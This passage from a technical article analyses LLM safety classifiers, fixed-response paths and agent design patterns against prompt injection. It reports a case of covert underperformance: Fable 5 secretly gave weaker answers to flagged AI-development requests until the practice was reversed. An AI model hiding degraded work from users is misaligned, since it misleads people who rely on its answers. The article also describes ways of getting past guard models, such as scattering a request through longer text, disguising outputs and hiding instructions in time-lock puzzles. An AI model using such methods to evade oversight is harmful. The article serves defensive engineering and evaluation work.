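Sun and colleagues' proof also covers randomised defences. In their setting, if the defender may block only a small, fixed share of harmless requests, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty with repeated attempts. Randomness therefore does little unless the operator also limits retries.

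### Anthropic's hidden safeguard

A more drastic option is to hide that a check has acted. Anthropic tried this in June 2026, when Fable 5 secretly gave weaker answers to requests for help with building frontier language models. The model's 319-page system card disclosed the practice. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

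*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's reasoning that recent models can speed up their own development. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the safeguard would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Others worried that they had paid for deliberately weakened answers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

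Anthropic gave up the secrecy about a day after the launch. Flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and developers would get a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Making them robust takes time, whereas a hidden safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests and be released quickly with few false positives. Anthropic called its decision to hide the safeguards the wrong tradeoff and apologised. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version.

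The technical argument for not revealing which attempts were flagged is sound. An attacker then has to judge whether each answer is worse than it should be, which is slow and uncertain. The attacker also can't easily find the edge of the filter, so the operator needs a smaller safety margin around it.

But a harmless user faces the same uncertainty and has more to lose. If the classifier flags a researcher by mistake, she gets a poor answer that looks like a good one, and she may build on it. She can't reword the request, switch models or appeal, because she doesn't know that anything happened. Users who were never flagged may also start to blame the check for ordinary mistakes. The shop's bare "I cannot process this request" frustrates a user flagged by mistake, but it doesn't mislead her.

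The visible version seems to have become fairly precise. By September, Anthropic saw few enough false positives in some categories, including the development of rival models, to charge for refusals in them. Harmless users need to know when a check has stopped or changed their answer, but they don't need the scores, the thresholds or the order of the checks, so an operator can still keep those secret.

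### The Amazon bypass and the retrained classifier

Retraining moves the decision boundary, so an attacker's knowledge can become outdated. In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked whether knowing how to defeat a spam filter would still be useful after the filter's next update. The bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026, which led to export controls on Fable 5, partly answers that question.

People disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one piece of attack code that Fable 5 had written. Anthropic also described the search for vulnerabilities as routine defensive work. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, told The Atlantic that it was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In that view, the classifier had only failed to block a harmless task that Anthropic had chosen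 to block as a precaution.

Anthropic retrained the classifier anyway, and by June 30 the new version blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The 99% figure applies to one technique as the researchers described it, and is weak evidence about modified versions. An attacker could also keep trying. Someone who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. (Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.) Retraining therefore works better alongside limits on repeated flags. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks also takes retries into account, giving a technique that needs many of them a lower score for ease of use.

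The retrained classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. The bypass seems to have done little direct harm, so the main benefit of retraining was probably that it helped get the model back on sale. An operator under less pressure could first run the retrained classifier in shadow mode, count the extra false flags, and then decide whether blocking the bypass justifies them.

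## Working out whether the attack surface shrinks

A retrained classifier catches more harmful requests, but the ones it misses still reach the main model. People often use "attack surface" without defining it, so a builder has to define it before judging whether a fixed-response path leaves a system less exposed.

The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, includes in a system's *attack surface* both the points where an attacker's input can influence the system and those where an attacker could take data out. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, proposes comparing two versions of a system by counting attack opportunities instead of bugs. It describes these opportunities along three dimensions: targets and enablers, channels and protocols, and access rights. For the electronics shop's assistant, the refund tool is a target, and the main model is an enabler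 because it can call that tool. The chat box is a channel, and permission to issue refunds without approval is an access right.

An attacker can also reach the system indirectly by writing to a file or database that it reads later, so stored text is part of the attack surface if they can use it to do damage.

These definitions don't measure how often attacks succeed. A system with one entry point has a small attack surface even if every attack through that point works. The table lists what an attacker's message can reach at the shop with and without a fixed-response path, assuming a blocking check.

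| What the attacker can influence | Without the path | With the path |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Every message reaches it | Messages that the classifier passes reach it |
| Refund tool, through the model | Any message that sways the model | Any message that passes the classifier and sways the model |
| Classifier | Doesn't exist | Every message reaches it |
| Routing code | Doesn't exist | Every message goes through it |
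| Log of flagged messages | Doesn't exist | Every flagged message ends up in it |

By this count, the path makes the shop's attack surface slightly larger, because it adds the classifier, the routing code and the log without removing the main model or the refund tool. But fewer harmful requests reach the model, which lowers the chance that an attack succeeds.

### Ten thousand harmful requests

Suppose 10,000 harmful requests arrive and the classifier flags 9,500. If the shop answers the flagged requests with a fixed response, none of them produces a harmful answer. If it instead sends them to the main model with an instruction to decline, and the model fails to decline 2% of the time, 190 produce harmful answers.

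The other 500 requests reach the main model in both designs. If the model complies with 10% of them, it gives 50 harmful answers. But the wording that got these requests past the classifier may also make the model more likely to comply, and at a 60% compliance rate it gives 300.

| Treatment of flagged requests | Model's compliance with missed requests | Harmful answers from flagged requests | Harmful answers from missed requests | Total |
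|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | 10% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Model told to decline | 10% | 190 | 50 | 240 |
| Fixed response | 60% | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Model told to decline | 60% | 190 | 300 | 490 |

The fixed response prevents 190 harmful answers whether the model complies with 10% or 60% of the missed requests, which is a 79% reduction in the first case and a 39% reduction in the second. The reduction also depends on how often the model fails to decline flagged requests. If it failed on only one in 1,000, the fixed response would prevent about ten harmful answers.

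The difference between 50 and 300 doesn't depend on how the shop replies to flagged requests. To reduce that difference, the shop needs a classifier that misses less, a model that resists more of what the classifier misses, or a check on the model's answers.

A compliance rate of 60% is plausible for skilled attackers because the unprotected model in Sharma and colleagues' test stopped only 14% of jailbreak attempts.

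The split between 9,500 and 500 also holds only if each attacker tries once. If everyone with a flagged request rewords it and one in five of the new versions passes, the main model receives another 1,900 harmful requests. At 10% compliance, it gives another 190 harmful answers, which raises the total with a fixed response from 50 to 240. An attacker who keeps rewording until a request passes has moved into the missed group, where the fixed response doesn't protect the model.

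### When one wording fools both the classifier and the model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for how often two safeguards fail on the same input. If the first fails with probability *p*₁ and the second with probability *p*₂, both fail with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. If the failures are independent, *ρ* is zero and the builder can simply multiply the two rates.

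In the example, the classifier misses 5% of harmful requests. Suppose the main model, without any special instruction, would comply with 10% of all 10,000. If these failures are independent, both occur for 0.5% of requests, giving 50 harmful answers. A correlation of 0.38 between them raises this to 3%, or 300 answers, even though both failure rates stay the same.

The correlation also reduces how much the classifier contributes. Without the classifier, the model would give 1,000 harmful answers. With independent failures, the classifier and the fixed response prevent 950 of them. With the correlation, the classifier still flags 95% of harmful requests, but only 700 harmful answers (70%) are prevented, because more of the flagged requests are ones the model would have refused anyway.

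Alotaibi and Ahmed saw an extreme case of this. They put seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and attacked each arrangement with 100 harmful requests. On Llama-2, a probe on the model's activations blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but the outcomes were almost the same as with no safeguard (a correlation of 0.965) because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. Another safeguard blocked only 295 prompts but changed the outcomes much more.

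The safeguard's strength also depended heavily on the kind of attack. An automated search that recombined stock sentences succeeded 74% of the time against unprotected Vicuna, but only 3% when a guard model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, screened the exchange. A second attack used a language model that rewrote its own requests after reading the replies. It succeeded 22% of the time without safeguards and 19% with the guard model. This attack tested only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts, so its better result against the guard model wasn't due to more attempts. It did better because its rewritten requests looked harmless to the guard model, whereas the stock sentences looked like a jailbreak.

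Stacking the six other safeguards helped less than their separate results suggested. Each one alone let through 65% to 75% of attacks on Vicuna. Multiplying the six rates gives a predicted success rate of 14% against the full stack. Counting the requests that beat each safeguard when it was tested alone gives 47%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the full stack, 57% of attacks succeeded.

The extra layers also increased refusals of harmless requests. With the guard model included, the full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests. Only 60 of those 83 had triggered a refusal when each safeguard ran alone.

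The experiment doesn't establish that the safeguards share a technical weakness. Two independent runs of the same attack on unprotected Vicuna had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Newer models and better classifiers may behave differently. But a builder can't assume that two safeguards fail independently just because they work differently, and multiplying published failure rates will usually make a system look safer than it is.

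### What the path adds

Attackers can attack the classifier directly because every message reaches it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but it correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections and only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The gap between the two sets was 6.5 percentage points for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B.

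Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts during training. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented harmful requests as business or research tasks. Nearly all the new prompts were harmful, while the public set included hundreds of harmless conversations, so the two scores don't measure quite the same skill. Even so, a shop that chose Qwen3Guard for its score on public tests could find it much less effective against attackers who use their own wording.

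Two of the ten models, including the one from IBM, sometimes wrote harmful content instead of a verdict. With fixed responses, users shouldn't see what the classifier writes, but if the program that reads its output only looks for the word "unsafe" and doesn't find it, the program may pass the request to the main model. The shop should accept only the exact labels it expects and treat anything else as a failed check. A classifier that returns only a score can't fail in this way.

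The classifier and the main model may also read different text. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that guard models which inspect long inputs in short pieces can miss harmful instructions that the main model understands from the whole input.

Routing code decides whether a request reaches the classifier at all and what happens after the verdict. While developing and testing Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks even if the classifier is perfect. Suppose the shop adds photo uploads to its chat, and the new code sends the customer's caption straight to the main model. An attacker could then avoid the classifier by putting his request in the caption, without any clever wording. The shop should therefore retest the whole path whenever it adds a way to send messages, not only when it changes the classifier.

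A stored reply adds almost nothing to the attack surface as long as it doesn't repeat the customer's words.

Logs are easier to overlook. The shop keeps flagged messages to review appeals and measure false positives. If an employee later asks an AI assistant to summarise the week's flags, the forger's text reaches a language model, perhaps one with access to customer records. The shop can reduce this risk by giving that assistant no tools and no other data. The shop should also delete flagged messages when staff no longer need them, since the messages may contain private details from wrongly flagged customers.

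These additions are usually small compared with the attack surface of a main model that can write anything and call tools. But attackers can use the classifier to deny service to harmless customers, so a builder should include that risk when comparing the system with and without the fixed-response path.

### Reading the input alone or the whole exchange

A better classifier can't always prevent missed requests, because the input may not contain enough information. The model can answer the same question about a drug with a safety warning or with instructions for misuse.

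Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that beat an earlier Anthropic design, in which one classifier checked the input and another checked only the output. In the first, the attacker scattered a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking text, and the model reassembled it. In the second, the model disguised its answer to look harmless to a classifier without access to the question.

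Such disguises can make the model much less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly on a graduate-level science test. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined both methods. Attackers therefore often get worse answers, but the gap between the two results suggests they could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Input filters also have a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. If an attacker hides an instruction in such a puzzle, a model with enough time can solve it and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter can't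 even detect that the prompt contains an instruction.

The result depends on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption and on a model built to behave this way, which Ball and colleagues acknowledge is contrived. It doesn't show whether real chatbots would solve such puzzles or how often real filters fail. But it does apply to the feature that makes an input classifier attractive, its use of far less computation than the main model.

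An output filter has more information because it can read both the prompt and the answer. But Ball and colleagues also proved that, in some cases, an answer can have harmful consequences that no efficient filter can recognise from the text. Their example of a hard judgement is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Anthropic replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It first checks the prompt alone, then keeps checking as the model writes. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair.

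Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by paying outsiders to break them. Each tester tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer. Anthropic ran the same kind of test on two later systems that also read the whole exchange.

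| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| A probe, then a probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate classifiers, but the counts are too small to establish a real difference. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries in the first two rows, or about 25%. If both systems were equally easy to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a 25% chance of being in the exchange classifier. The chance of finding two or fewer there is also about 25%, so luck could easily explain the result.

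The 95% confidence interval is wide. The exchange classifier's true rate could be anywhere from about a twentieth of the older design's to about twice as high. If its rate is a little under half the older design's, testers would need to find roughly 60 vulnerabilities to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference. At the observed rates, with queries divided equally between the two designs, that would take over four million queries.

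The three newer systems combined had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is stronger evidence of an improvement. If all four systems were equally easy to break, the older one would have at least 13 of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time. But the later systems also used newer classifiers, and Anthropic had replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards. Even if the improvement is real, reading the whole exchange may not explain all of it.

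Even these calculations are too generous, because they treat every query as an independent attempt. One tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea, so the number of people and methods matters more than the number of queries. Anthropic also counted queries only from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to leave out people who weren't attacking the system. A classifier's decisions therefore affected which queries counted.

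The first two tests also used different models. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because earlier work found that the classifier mostly determines how well the whole system resists attacks. But if one model complies with more of the missed requests than the other, that will look like a difference between the classifiers.

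*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each test must measure its quantity accurately. The paper likens breaking the first condition to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More data wouldn't fix that comparison, or one between two classifiers tested on different models.

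Testers found four methods that worked on all eight questions against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. They found only one such method against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. This supports the newer design, but a single success is weak evidence about how long the next attacker would need. Paid testers found no such method against the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

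An exchange classifier reads the main model's answer, so the main model has to run. This conflicts with the purpose of a fixed-response path, but a system can use both. A blocking check on the input sends the clearest cases to the fixed response, and an exchange classifier checks the conversations that pass. Anthropic used its input classifier as the exchange classifier without special training, so a builder may not need to develop two classifiers.

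In the earlier example, the second check could prevent more harmful answers than the fixed response. If the model gives 300 harmful answers to missed requests and the exchange classifier stops 80% of them, it prevents 240, compared with 190 for the fixed response. For an assistant with tools, the exchange classifier must also check each tool call before it runs.

### Keeping the model away from more inputs and actions

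These classifiers are all meant to make successful attacks rarer, but a builder can also limit what a successful attack can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends designing agents so that text they have read from an untrusted source cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects.

The simplest design for the shop is a fixed menu without a language model. The customer presses "Return an item" or "Report fraud", and ordinary code handles the request, so there is no model to manipulate through wording. The fraud victim would do well here, since the shop has already planned for her problem. The customer who wants to know whether she can replace her laptop's battery gets an answer only if the shop has written one.

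In the action-selector pattern, customers still write in their own words, but the language model can only select from a list of prepared actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give examples such as retrieving a link to the customer's last order or directing her to the page where she can change her password. The model doesn't receive the results of the action or write the reply. Even an attacker who completely controls the model's selection can only trigger actions on the list.

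The model's compliance rate then matters much less. In the example with 10,000 harmful requests, an action selector would write no harmful answers, whether or not a classifier flagged the requests. But the protection still depends on what the listed actions allow. If one action shows any order when given its number, an attacker can ask for someone else's order, so each action has to check who the customer is and what she may do.

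The shop could use this design for refunds. The prepared action would look up the purchase in the shop's sales records and refund only the original payment method. The forger could persuade the model to select this action, but his fake receipt would not affect the refund because the action never reads receipts. A genuine customer whose purchase is missing from the records would need help from staff.

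Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare several designs for a furniture shop's chatbot. One uses a classifier to decide whether each message is about furniture, much like the electronics shop's input check. An attacker can get around it by combining a furniture question with an unrelated request, because the system classifies each message as a whole. A stricter version compares the message with a list of approved requests and carries out the closest match. An attacker may be able to manipulate the comparison, but the system still executes only approved requests. This version blocks customers who ask harmless questions that the list doesn't cover.

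In a third version, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call context minimisation, a model writes the reply without seeing the customer's message. The system first turns the message into a database search, then removes it and has the model summarise the results. If a customer asks for laptop prices and adds an instruction to offer a large discount, the instruction may affect the search, but it never reaches the model that writes the reply.

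| Design | What an attacker can control at worst | What harmless customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-response path alone | Everything the main model can write or do, once a request passes | Answers to wrongly flagged requests |
| Main model without tools | What the model writes | Refunds and other actions in the chat |
| Context minimisation | Which search the system runs | Replies that take account of how they asked |
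| Action selector | Which prepared action runs | Answers to questions outside the list |
| Fixed menu | Which button he presses | The ability to ask in their own words |

Text from outside needs similar limits. If the shop's assistant reads product reviews, a separate model without tools can read each one and return only "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether the review mentions a broken hinge. A malicious review can then affect the answer about itself, but any instructions in it don't reach the assistant. The customer loses details such as how the hinge broke.

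These restrictions can remove much of the reason for using a language model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that finds and organises files on a computer. Limiting it to a fixed set of commands makes it immune to instructions planted in files, because it never reads the files, but it also loses most of its ability to find files from a vague description. A shop's AI assistant can take fewer consequential actions, so the shop can restrict only those. The assistant could answer questions about laptops in free text, with an input check and no tools, and handle refunds through prepared actions.

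### Checking a claim of reduced exposure

Suppose a vendor tells the shop that its filter "cuts the attack surface by 95%". The shop should ask these questions before it relies on the number:

1. **What fell by 95%?** The vendor may mean that the filter flags 95% of harmful test requests. The main model and its tools remain reachable through the other 5%.
2. **What does the model do with the requests that pass?** The vendor should measure this on the missed requests themselves. The model's refusal rate on all harmful requests can be far too optimistic.
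3. **How many flagged requests would the model have answered?** To find out, testers can send the flagged requests to an isolated copy of the model without the filter. If it refuses nearly all of them, the filter prevents little harm.
4. **What is the comparison?** A fixed response may look excellent beside an unprotected model but save little compared with a model that reliably follows an instruction to decline. Both tests should use the same main model, requests, scoring and number of attempts.
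5. **Did the testers attack the complete system?** Results for separate components don't show how the assembled system behaves. The testers should know how the defence works, adapt to it and use more than one kind of attack.
6. **How many successful attacks support the claim?** The vendor should give the number of successes, attempts and independent testers, with a confidence interval. One success in 198,000 queries sounds almost perfect, but the true rate could still be about 24 per million, which is higher than the rate Anthropic measured for its older design.
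7. **Which new components read the attacker's text?** The list should include the classifier, the routing code and any program that processes the logs. The vendor should also explain what happens when each one fails.
8. **Does the classifier see everything the model sees?** The shop should test long messages, attachments, earlier turns and tool results, and compare the text that reaches each component.
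9. **What can an attacker do after one miss?** If a single missed request can issue a large refund, the shop should restrict the refund tool before it pays for a slightly better classifier.
10. **What did harmless users lose in the same test?** A filter that blocks every request would pass most security tests. The vendor should report false positives at the same threshold as the attack results, including those for the groups most likely to be wrongly flagged.
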